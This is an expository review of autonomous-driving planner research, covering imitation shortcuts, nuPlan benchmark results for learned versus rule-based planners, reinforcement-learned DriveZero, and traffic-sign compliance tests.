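Hiding the speed from the clone would not solve the problem, because it needs to know its speed to judge when to brake. Instead, Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the camera image as a second task. This pushes it to notice the things in the scene that determine speed, such as traffic lights and free road. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the share of successful drives changed as follows:

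| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Moderate | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

Some cars still got stuck, and even the improved clone failed in three-quarters of the drives in dense traffic.

Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. De Haan and colleagues argue that mistaking an effect for a cause often produces what others describe as distribution shift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some researchers reject this and blame feedback, in which the policy's actions change what it sees next. In practice, the two accounts lead to overlapping remedies, since a policy that drives during training soon meets situations in which the shortcut fails. The same paper describes this family of failures as unsolved. Each instance has needed its own fix or laborious questioning of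 an expert, as in DAgger.

### Withholding the shortcuts until later

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), from KE:SAI, a research organisation that works on autonomous driving, uses the order of training to discourage shortcuts. Its policy receives the current front camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the route. Policies can also take a shortcut by steering towards the target points, which is easier than interpreting the road, and they do so even when a point lies off the road.

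The training has three stages:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to interpret the camera images by marking out the road and the objects on it. It has neither the speed nor the target points.
2. In midtraining, the engineers attach a planner that receives the speed, and the policy learns to drive without target points.
3. In posttraining, they freeze the part that interprets images and add the target points. They hide each point with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples ($0.91^3$) have no points at all.

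This worked better than giving the planner target points from the start, with the same amount of computing. KE:SAI also lists as central a diffusion planner, which can commit to one branch of a fork, and the earlier camera image, which lets the policy see how the scene is moving instead of inferring it from its own speed. This image is a form of memory, so memory can help when the policy has learned to use it for the right purpose. However, the planner still receives the speed in midtraining, and the procedure does not prevent the planner from copying it.

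The policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day, on one computer with eight graphics processors. Using the same weights, it performed about as well as the best published policies of its kind on each of six benchmarks. It also scored higher than two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. The first of those versions trained on 80,000 hours.

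### How far imitation alone gets

The policies in KE:SAI's six-benchmark comparison all learned only by imitating human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning. The result shows that a small, open system can match the best systems trained purely by imitation, but not how much feedback or penalties would add. Imitating a program can also produce high scores. The system in *LEAD* (2025) reached a driving score of 95 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive after its developers changed the program it imitated to react only to what the learner could also see.

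Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners based on imitation or written rules work well in regular driving but struggle in new scenarios. In a September 2026 talk summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger presented a test that pairs familiar routes with versions containing new objects and situations. Several leading policies did much worse on the new versions. Some had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored unfamiliar ones.

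Most driving policies still learn in open loop, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, though some developers now add closed-loop training. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) uses no human trajectories. Geiger also reported that reinforcement learning on reconstructions of real dangerous scenes, added after pre-training, cut collisions by 45%. Matching that gain with recordings alone would have taken about 14 times as much pre-training data.

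## The nuPlan driving benchmark: written rules and search against learned copies

Lu and colleagues kept a learned copy of human driving and added penalties to its training. Engineers can instead write a definition of good driving and have a planner search for the path that fits it best. nuPlan, a dataset and simulator built from 1,300 hours of human driving, lets researchers compare the two approaches on the same scenes.

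### What nuPlan measures

Each test starts from a recorded scene and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby, so nuPlan tests decisions and not eyesight. It produces three scores, each from 0 to 100:

- The open-loop score measures how closely the planner predicts the human's path over the next eight seconds. A prediction that is too far off scores zero for that scene.
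- For the non-reactive closed-loop score, the planner drives while all other road users replay their recorded movements.
- For the reactive closed-loop score, the planner drives while the other vehicles adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule.

Both closed-loop scores start from a weighted average of time to collision, progress along the human's route, compliance with the speed limit, and comfort. nuPlan then multiplies this average by penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction, and failing to make progress. Most of these failures reduce the scene's score to zero.

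### Good predictors that drove badly

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran a range of planners on 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as turns and lane following in traffic:

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
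| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules and search | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | One rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Recorded human path | Replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The three planners that predicted the human driver most accurately were also the worst at driving. In one scene, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human but stayed on the road, so its open-loop score was low and its closed-loop score was high. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors compounded until the car left the road.

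PDM-Open is a small network that Dauner and colleagues built as a baseline. It receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. It still had the best open-loop score, so a planner can predict human driving well, by this measure, without any data on the traffic around it.

The copycat problem from the previous section probably contributes too. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the centre line. When they added two seconds of the car's past motion to its input, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its reactive score fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, which drives best among the learned planners, receives no information about the car's own motion.

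The conflict between the two kinds of score is also partly due to the design of the test. The open-loop score covers eight seconds, but nuPlan's controller, the program that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration, uses only the first two. Dauner and colleagues exploited this in PDM-Hybrid, which keeps PDM-Closed's path for two seconds and uses a network to adjust the rest. It scored 84 in open loop and 92 in the reactive test. When the network adjusted the whole path, the reactive score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, although its learned part had no effect on how the car drove.

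### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model dates from 2000. A search through the map picks a chain of lanes to follow, and the car stays on their centre line. The model decides only how hard to accelerate or brake:

$$\text{acceleration} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^{*}/s)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead, $s^{*}$ a safety margin and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply the car reduces its acceleration as it nears its target speed. An engineer chooses the constants by hand.

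Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², a margin of 20 m and an exponent of 4. On an empty road it accelerates at 0.59 m/s². With a vehicle 40 m ahead, it accelerates at 0.34 m/s². If the gap is 20 m it slows at 0.41 m/s², and if the gap is 10 m it brakes at 3.4 m/s².

This formula beat the best learned planner by 77 to 72 in the reactive test and by 76 to 73 in the non-reactive one. Researchers working on learned planners had often argued that written rules generalise badly, and Dauner and colleagues point out that many had left rule-based planners out of their comparisons.

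### PDM-Closed, step by step

With a single target speed, the Intelligent Driver Model was too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. PDM-Closed tries several speeds and compares the results:

1. It searches the map for a route and extracts the centre line.
2. It predicts where other road users will go by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals, each four seconds long. They combine five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (on the centre line, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right). The Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration in each.
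4. It simulates each proposal with the same kind of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses, because the car does not always follow a planned path exactly.
5. It scores the simulated paths.
6. It selects the path with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds. If even this path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop instead.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score in step 5 as

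$$C_{\text{collision}}\; C_{\text{area}}\; C_{\text{progress}} \sum_{k} w_k C_k.$$

The three factors that multiply the sum penalise collisions, leaving the drivable area and standing still. The sum is a weighted average of time to collision, driving direction, speed, progress and comfort. Suppose the fastest proposal has a sum of 0.95 but would hit another vehicle, and a slower one has a sum of 0.70 with no collision. The collision factor reduces the first proposal's score to zero, so the planner chooses the second. In Lu and colleagues' reward, by contrast, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a collision. PDM-Closed can still crash if its prediction is wrong, for instance if another vehicle brakes when the planner assumed it would keep a constant speed.

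No single component explains the rise from 77 to 92. The reactive score was 89 without the sideways positions, 88 without the range of speeds and 86 without the prediction of other road users.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring function behind PDM-Closed's 92 closely resembles nuPlan's own metric. PDM-Closed therefore searches for the path that will score highest on the benchmark, while the learned planners were trained to match a human. Part of its lead must come from this. But the Intelligent Driver Model, which has no scoring function, also beat the learned planners, so the resemblance affects the size of PDM-Closed's lead more than whether it leads at all.

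### More realistic traffic

The benchmark's other vehicles also behave unrealistically. In the non-reactive test they ignore the planner's car, which makes them too aggressive. In the reactive test they stick to their centre lines and follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them too passive, and easy for a planner built on the same model to predict.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the rule-following vehicles with learned ones. A diffusion model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, and the rest replay the recording. These vehicles can edge sideways, give way and change lanes, and their times to collision match the recordings more closely than those of the rule-following vehicles do. The table gives each planner's reactive score with rule-following traffic and then with learned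 traffic:

| Planner | Type | Random scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 91.3 → 90.5 | 76.1 → 67.4 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 56.5 → 59.8 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 60.9 → 66.2 | 49.1 → 55.7 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 68.6 → 66.3 | 52.4 → 51.1 |
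| PlanTF | Learned | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| Recorded human path | Replay | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |

The rule-based and hybrid planners lost about one or two points in random scenes and five to nine in hard ones. Four of the five learned planners gained up to 13 points, while the fifth, RasterModel, lost a little. PDM-Closed still scored higher than every learned planner in random scenes, but PlanTF and Diffusion Planner overtook it in hard ones.

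Simple traffic had therefore made the written rules look better than they are, though the result for hard scenes is difficult to interpret. According to Ghosh and colleagues, those scenes were chosen because PDM-Closed fails in them. The learned vehicles also imitate recorded drivers, as the learned planners do, so the planners may do better among them than they would in real traffic.

### Rules that allow a lane change

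PDM-Closed never changes lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempts to do so often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. The planner also fixes its route at the start, so a parked van can block it permanently.

Ghosh and colleagues removed these limits in a rule-based planner called RAD. It replans its route at every step and includes neighbouring lanes, even oncoming ones, among its options. It also considers manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving, and favours paths that end nearer the destination. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving in the wrong direction, so that it can go round.

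RAD's reactive score in hard scenes with rule-following traffic was 80.5, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. On InterPlan, a benchmark that adds obstacles and extra road users to nuPlan scenes, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. Many of the scenes labelled hard needed a lane change rather than a deeper understanding of traffic. However, somebody has to decide when the planner may relax a rule, and a planner that wrongly classifies the road as blocked may now enter the oncoming lane.

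The same paper introduces LAD, a small language model trained on human paths and text about driving scenes. It can produce a path in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 if it first writes a ten-token explanation. It scored 70.8 in the hard scenes, a little above earlier learned planners and well below RAD. A combination of LAD and RAD scored 74 on InterPlan, only two points more than the rules alone.

### Tree search on the streets of Las Vegas

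In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Motional, a self-driving car company, took a planner that combines search and learning onto public roads. The planner controls only the car's speed along its lane and works in two stages.

The first stage is a tree search over an eight-second horizon. Each half-second step uses one of five values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which gives $5^{16}$ possible sequences, about 150 billion. Monte Carlo tree search explores a small part of them by trying an action, estimating what would follow, and using the result to select what to try next, so it soon stops exploring branches that lead to simulated crashes. A handwritten reward penalises collisions, short gaps, harsh acceleration and departures from the speed limit. After 400 rounds, the search passes 100 promising sequences to the second stage.

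The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations the reward that would explain them. Tomov and colleagues trained a network on 1,360 hours of expert driving to give each candidate path $i$ a score $z_i$, so that the probability of the path closest to the human's,

$$P(\text{path } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

is as high as possible. The search thus settles whether to slow down, and the learned score settles how gradually. Imitation only chooses among paths that the search has already found promising.

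Tomov and colleagues compared this planner with the tree search alone and with an older planner, DriveIRL, which applies a learned score to a fixed menu of paths. A variant of DriveIRL has a safety filter that removes paths likely to end in a collision. A safety driver sat in the car and took over when its behaviour seemed unsafe:

| Planner | Simulated runs with a front collision | Miles on the road | Miles per safety takeover |
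|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 3% | 268 | 17.9 |
| Tree search alone | 4% | 116 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 3% | 88 | 6.8 |
| DriveIRL | 5% | 64 | 1.4 |

The planners performed similarly in simulation but differed by a factor of 12 on the road. Some of that difference comes from judgements about when to take over. When Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers afterwards, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. The distances are also short, and TreeIRL's figure rests on 15 takeovers. Four were at traffic lights, and none were for failing to follow another car or react to one cutting in. A car that needs help every 18 miles is far from driving without a human driver, but the test shows that tree search can run fast enough to drive in city traffic.

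Tomov and colleagues selected their own nuPlan scenes and reported separate measures, so their scores are not comparable with the others in this section. They object to combining the measures into one number, which can hide a serious weakness.

### DriveZero: practice instead of demonstrations

The learned planners that lost to PDM-Closed in 2023 were all trained to copy human driving. Wang and other engineers at the car maker Xiaomi developed DriveZero, which begins with a policy called DriveRL that is trained by reinforcement learning from a random start. Recorded scenes supply the roads, traffic and destinations, but DriveRL is never trained to match the path the human took. The human driver still influences the training, because the destinations are points that the recorded car later reached.

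What DriveRL earns at step $t$ depends on whether a serious failure, or hard event, ends the run there:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if a hard event occurs,} \\[4pt] g_t + \dfrac{q_{t,1}\, q_{t,2} \cdots q_{t,6}}{110} & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

$h_t$ is the penalty for the hard event: 1 for a collision, or a base amount of 2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. $g_t$ is a one-off bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 m of a goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

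Because the six scores are multiplied, a good one cannot make up for a bad one. If five are perfect and the car's time to collision scores 0.2, the step earns a fifth of its possible reward. If all six are 0.9, it earns 53%. A run lasts up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds. Perfect driving throughout earns 1 in total, and a single collision subtracts 1.

DriveRL trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which ran nearly 200,000 simulated scenes at once. In half of the scenes the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and in the rest they followed an approximation of the Intelligent Driver Model. Occasionally a vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop, which is rare in the recordings.

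When it drives, DriveRL can also search before it acts:

1. It takes the action that the policy prefers and samples up to 63 alternatives from the same policy.
2. It simulates each for five steps, with the policy choosing the later actions and the other road users continuing roughly as they were.
3. It adds up the rewards over the five steps, then adds the critic's estimate of what will follow. The critic is a second network that learned during training to predict future reward.
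4. It switches to the best alternative only if that beats the preferred action by at least 0.03, since smaller differences may come from errors in the prediction.

For a run without a hard event, the total in step 3 is

$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \gamma^{\ell} r_\ell + \gamma^{5}\, V(o_5),$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount and $V(o_5)$ is the critic's estimate after the fifth step. Wang gives these nuPlan scores, all with the original traffic:

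| Planner | Standard, non-reactive | Standard, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

Most of the gain came from training, while search added about half a point on average over six tests. Two earlier systems that also trained without human demonstrations, CaRL and GigaFlow, had already outscored PDM-Closed on the standard scenes.

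These results change the meaning of the 2023 comparison because PDM-Closed and DriveRL both depend on a written definition of good driving. PDM-Closed applies it to 15 paths at a time while the car is moving, and DriveRL applied it mostly beforehand, over billions of simulated steps. The planners without such a definition do worst in rule-following traffic.

### From exact data to cameras

DriveRL receives exact data about the scene, which a car on the road does not have. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, DriveZero itself, to imitate DriveRL, rather than a human driver, by predicting its paths from camera images.

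They tested it on NAVSIM, which takes its scenes from nuPlan. The policy plans four seconds ahead from the current camera images, and a program scores the plan for collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, comfort and progress. This score, called the Predictive Driver Model Score, shares its name and much of its content with PDM-Closed. The traffic does not react, and the policy gets no new images during the four seconds. But unlike nuPlan's open-loop score, NAVSIM's does not require the plan to resemble the human's. This may be why it tracked closed-loop results fairly well in the eight-system comparison in the first section.

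DriveZero scored 94.8, level with the human driver, and 95.3 when trained on 237,000 additional simulated scenes. As with PDM-Closed, the scoring measure is partly built into the system, because DriveZero generates 64 candidate paths and picks one using a network trained to predict the NAVSIM score.

Replacing human paths with DriveRL's did not by itself improve the policy. In a comparison with a smaller vision network, the policy scored 93.9 when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. It reached 94.4 only when Wang and colleagues also had DriveRL drive to other destinations from the same scenes, which added paths that a recording of a single human drive does not contain.

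### Does imitation still help?

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the value of human recordings in a different setting. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. They added inputs for the route and the car's own motion and trained only these and the path-planning layers, leaving the vision network and the part that tracks the vehicle ahead unchanged. The closed-loop part of the training used AlpaSim, which reconstructs real scenes.

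The method is a form of DAgger with a program as the teacher. The policy drives, and the program, which has access to the map, works out a path from wherever the car ends up back to where it should be. The program corrects only the steering. A rule-based layer sets the speed to the lowest of three values: the planned speed, a limit for the bend ahead, and a limit for the distance to the vehicle in front.

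The original openpilot failed outright in 247 of 433 test scenes, by crashing, leaving the road or leaving the route. It failed in 91 after training on human recordings with the route as a new input, and in about 35 after training in closed loop. Without the self-correction samples, its performance fell nearly to the level it had reached with the recordings. By contrast, imitating the human recordings or copying human speeds either brought no measurable gain or did harm.

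In these tests, copying more human driving added little once a capable policy was learning from its own mistakes. Human driving could still be useful as training data, since openpilot's vision network had already learned from a large amount of real driving and the tests could not detect improvements smaller than about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the written speed rule's limit for the vehicle in front, failures rose from about 35 to 103, and 76 of those were front collisions.

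Gao and colleagues also found that a planner can score high on NAVSIM and still drive poorly. DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM but 0.35 out of 1 in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. Their own policy scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.91 in AlpaSim. The AlpaSim comparison favours their policy because it had trained there and DrivoR had not. In HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, where neither had trained, their policy still did better, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.46 to DrivoR's 0.32.

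### When the human scores below the machine

DriveRL outscored the human in all six of Wang's nuPlan tests, but the human's score comes from replaying a recorded path, which doesn't adjust to surrounding traffic. In the reactive test, the other vehicles no longer move as they did in the recording, so the replayed car can hit one that its driver would have avoided. In Peng and colleagues' more lifelike traffic, the human's score in random scenes rises from 75.9 to 94.3. DriveRL scored 95.0 in the same scenes with the simpler traffic. Most of its apparent lead in the reactive test therefore comes from the replayed car's inability to react.

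The non-reactive comparison is fairer, and DriveRL's lead there is smaller: 1.6 points on the standard scenes. But the controller sometimes drifts from the recorded path, as Dauner and colleagues note, and the replay cannot correct for this.

On NAVSIM, the human has full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, and loses points almost entirely on progress:

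| | Human | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero scores higher than the human because it makes more progress, but it is slightly worse on all three safety measures. Wang shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Some of these drivers were probably just slow, and others may have had a reason that isn't in the recording, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

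nuPlan's score also leaves out red-light violations. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for obeying traffic lights in a separate experiment, the violation rate fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Choosing between the two versions by nuPlan score would therefore favour the one that runs more red lights. The version of DriveRL that beat the human was trained without this reward.

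The scores are also a poor guide to absolute safety. On the standard non-reactive scenes, DriveRL's collision score of 98.75 means it caused a collision in at least 1.25% of runs, or about one for every 20 minutes of simulated driving. The rate on a real road would be lower, because these scenes are harder than an average drive and replayed traffic cannot get out of the way. But all 1,118 scenes last less than five hours in total, which is far too short to measure how often a good driver crashes.

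## Traffic signs: rules that driving policies did not pick up

A planner can score well on nuPlan and still run red lights, because the score does not count red-light violations. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, September 2026) tests planners in scenes that each focus on one traffic sign. Existing planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in fewer than 10% of scenes. After further training on examples of compliant driving, an imitation planner did both in 72% of scenes. Most of the planners received no input showing that the signs were there, so their low scores do not establish that ordinary imitation fails to teach rules.

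### From a sign to an automatic check

The team started from Russian traffic signs, which follow an international convention, and kept those that impose a definite duty on the driver. They left out warnings and signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, then dropped any that did not appear in Moscow's sign database, which left 34 signs. The six other countries the team compared have equivalents for between 84% (France) and 100% (Turkey) of these signs.

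For each sign, the team wrote a rule and a checker, a small program that monitors the simulated car where the sign applies and records any violation. The car must slow to the posted speed after a speed limit sign, change lanes to get round an obstacle at a detour sign, and give way to pedestrians at a crosswalk. Three signs only end a restriction, so the team tested them together with the sign that starts it. Three others have the same legal effect and share a test. The 34 signs therefore give 29 types of scene: six about priority, four about speed, eight about obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven about routing, such as no-entry signs and one-way roads.

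The checks run in a driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MetaDrive*. Planners that use signs receive them as data, not camera images, so the benchmark does not test whether a car can recognise a sign.

### Scenes that tempt the car

Randomly generated scenes seldom test whether a car follows a rule, because the car may reach a give-way sign when nobody is coming, or already be driving at the posted limit. The team arranged the scenes so that the car has to make a decision to obey the sign. For routing signs, they searched real maps of Moscow for places with two routes to the same destination and made the shorter one illegal. In give-way scenes, a convoy waits on the main road and sets off just as the car approaches. At crosswalks, some pedestrians arrive late or one after another.

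Each type of scene uses 100 maps, and each map has ten variations that differ in features such as starting lane, initial speed and traffic density. The team kept a fifth of the maps for testing, which gives 5,800 test scenes (29 types × 20 maps × 10 variations) and leaves 23,200 for training.

A car passes a scene only if the checker records no violation and the car reaches its destination. Without the second condition, a car that never moved, or crashed just before a forbidden turn, would pass. The overall score is the average pass rate across the 29 types.

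### What the planners scored

Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. Eight are standard planners: five versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the nuPlan comparison; two planners trained by reinforcement learning, PPO and CaRL; and PlanT-2, which learned by imitation. Another eight are the same planners with explicit constraints on their actions near signs, such as hard braking before a stop line. The team left the underlying planners unchanged and gave the constraints direct access to the rule under test. The last is a version of PlanT-2 that received further training, or fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each planner arrived, whether legally or not, and then the percentage it passed:

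| Planner | Arrived | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 66.4 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| PPO | 67.9 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | 73.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, constrained | 79.2 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 59.7 | 76.9 |
| PPO, constrained | 79.6 | 77.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 64.4 | 77.4 |
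| CaRL, constrained | 81.3 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| PlanT-2, constrained | 70.7 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |

The standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%, and two slower variants of the Intelligent Driver Model shared the top score. Of the standard planners, CaRL arrived most often and had the highest conventional driving score, but only about one in 25 of its arrivals was legal. With constraints, CaRL had the best result of all, at 80.0%.

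In the fine-tuning data, when a sign restricts the direction of travel, the route given to the planner leads down the forbidden road. If the test scenes work the same way, the standard planners scored near zero on routing because they followed the route they were given.

### Fine-tuning on compliant runs

The constrained planners also served as demonstrators. The team had all eight drive the training scenes, and redrew the details of a scene for any planner that failed it. They kept only runs that obeyed the sign and arrived. From these they selected up to two per scene, using a score that combines speed $v$ and comfort $s$, each on a standard scale:

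$$Q = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,v\,s}{\beta^2 v + s}, \qquad \beta = 0.25.$$

A run with 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for comfort scores 0.86, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.51. The selection therefore favours faster driving among legal runs. It produced 36,828 demonstrations. The team used about four-fifths of them for training and the rest for validation.

PlanT-2 also needed new inputs. The team added signs to the list of objects it receives. They also added a memory of the sign currently in force and its posted value, so that the model can still follow a speed limit after the car has passed the sign. These inputs and a new output for speed made the network 0.4% larger.

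The training went beyond plain copying in other ways. The team gave extra weight to moments when a sign requires a decision, and limited each family of signs to a quarter of a training batch. They also showed the policy each frame from a position 1 m to the side and turned by 5 degrees, with the original path as the target, so it could learn to recover from small deviations. For minimum-speed signs, they replaced the demonstrated speed with a target 3 km/h above the posted value.

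Fine-tuning raised PlanT-2's score from 5.9% to 72.3% and cut its collision rate from 43.3% to 12.0%. On obstacle scenes, the fine-tuned model outscored every planner that supplied its demonstrations, which is possible because it learned from a selection of their best runs.

### What still goes wrong

In most of the remaining failures, the fine-tuned planner broke no rule but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the test scenes, while it violated the sign in only 3.4%. In scenes with a sign that permits only going straight on or turning right, it never broke the rule but passed just 36%, because it often crashed or left the road.

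Smirnova and colleagues conclude that the planner's main weakness is carrying out the route, not recognising the rule. The figures only partly support this, because a car that crashes early may never reach the point where it could break the rule. Without those crashes, the planner would probably have disobeyed in more than 3.4% of scenes.

Crosswalks and roundabouts together accounted for 36% of the planner's violations, and it obeyed the rule in about 81% of scenes of each kind. The right response to a no-entry sign is always the same, but the right response at a crosswalk depends on who is near it and when they will step out, so a planner can identify the sign correctly and still misjudge the pedestrian.

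### Could the planners see the signs?

For the most part, the driving policies could not have picked up the rules for traffic signs. The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula with no term for signs. The standard PPO planner that Li and colleagues describe receives the distances to nearby obstacles, the car's own state, and checkpoints along the route. The planner's reward encourages progress and speed, and the only "traffic rule violation" measured in their experiments is driving off the road.

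The other two planners had inputs for some signs. CaRL's include stop signs, speed signs and the current speed limit (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, *CaRL*, 2025). PlanT-2's include stop signs, traffic lights and one of four speed limits (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, *PlanT 2.0*, 2025). Neither has an input for no-entry or bus lane signs. It is also unclear whether the benchmark supplied the inputs they did have. Smirnova and colleagues write that the standard planners had no explicit access to traffic rules, but mention among the benchmark's limitations that planners receive structured information about signs. The second remark may apply only to the constrained and fine-tuned versions.

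Much of the gap therefore comes from missing information, as at the junction with the unseen traffic light in the worked example. The unmodified PlanT-2 receives the same input whether or not a road has a no-entry sign.

To check whether the fine-tuned planner was using the signs, the team hid the sign types in 580 test scenes but left the plates in place as unidentified objects. The planner's score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which shows that it relies on knowing which sign is present. The test does not show how well PlanT-2 would have done if trained on the same compliant runs without sign inputs, because hiding an input from a policy that has learned to depend on it can cause extra errors. The team also did not try adding the inputs without the new demonstrations.

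The rates for individual signs also need careful interpretation. In the 580 scenes, the planner with full inputs obeyed the sign 90.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% in the full test. At crosswalks, it obeyed the rule every time in the 580 scenes, but about 81% of the time in the full test. The smaller set had only 20 scenes for each type of sign, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such differences.

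Missing signs may not be the only reason for the low scores. Jaeger and colleagues penalised CaRL for exceeding the speed limit during training, yet it passed only 10% of the speed scenes. PlanT-2 passed 30%, while variants of the Intelligent Driver Model with no speed-limit input passed up to 35%, probably because they drive more slowly. If CaRL and PlanT-2 received the speed limits, they used them poorly.

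The change of simulator is another likely cause. The code for an earlier version of the benchmark, emb-ai's *TrafficRuleBench*, uses the original researchers' released weights for CaRL and PlanT-2, and neither planner had trained in MetaDrive. PlanT-2 completed 98.8% of the route length on one benchmark in CARLA, the simulator it had trained in, but reached its destination in only 56% of the traffic-sign scenes. It transfers poorly even within CARLA. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left the test town out of PlanT-2's training data, its score on long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Fine-tuning gave PlanT-2 practice in MetaDrive as well as examples of the rules.

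### Who taught PlanT-2

The unmodified PlanT-2 learned from a program called PDM-Lite rather than from human drivers. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), a study of PlanT-2's internal workings, describes PDM-Lite as a rule-based planner that predicts collisions with a simple model of the car's motion and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. PDM-Lite supplied about 500,000 training examples. Jaeger and colleagues add that it also receives advance information from CARLA about the type of scenario ahead and uses special rules for some types. The 5.9% score is therefore little evidence of what a policy can learn from human drivers, who do respond to signs.

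A policy can also fail to use a sign that is in its input. Roadworks in CARLA always consist of a warning sign followed by cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT-2 failed to react to the obstacle. Responding to the cones had always been enough in its training data, so it could match the demonstrations without using the sign.

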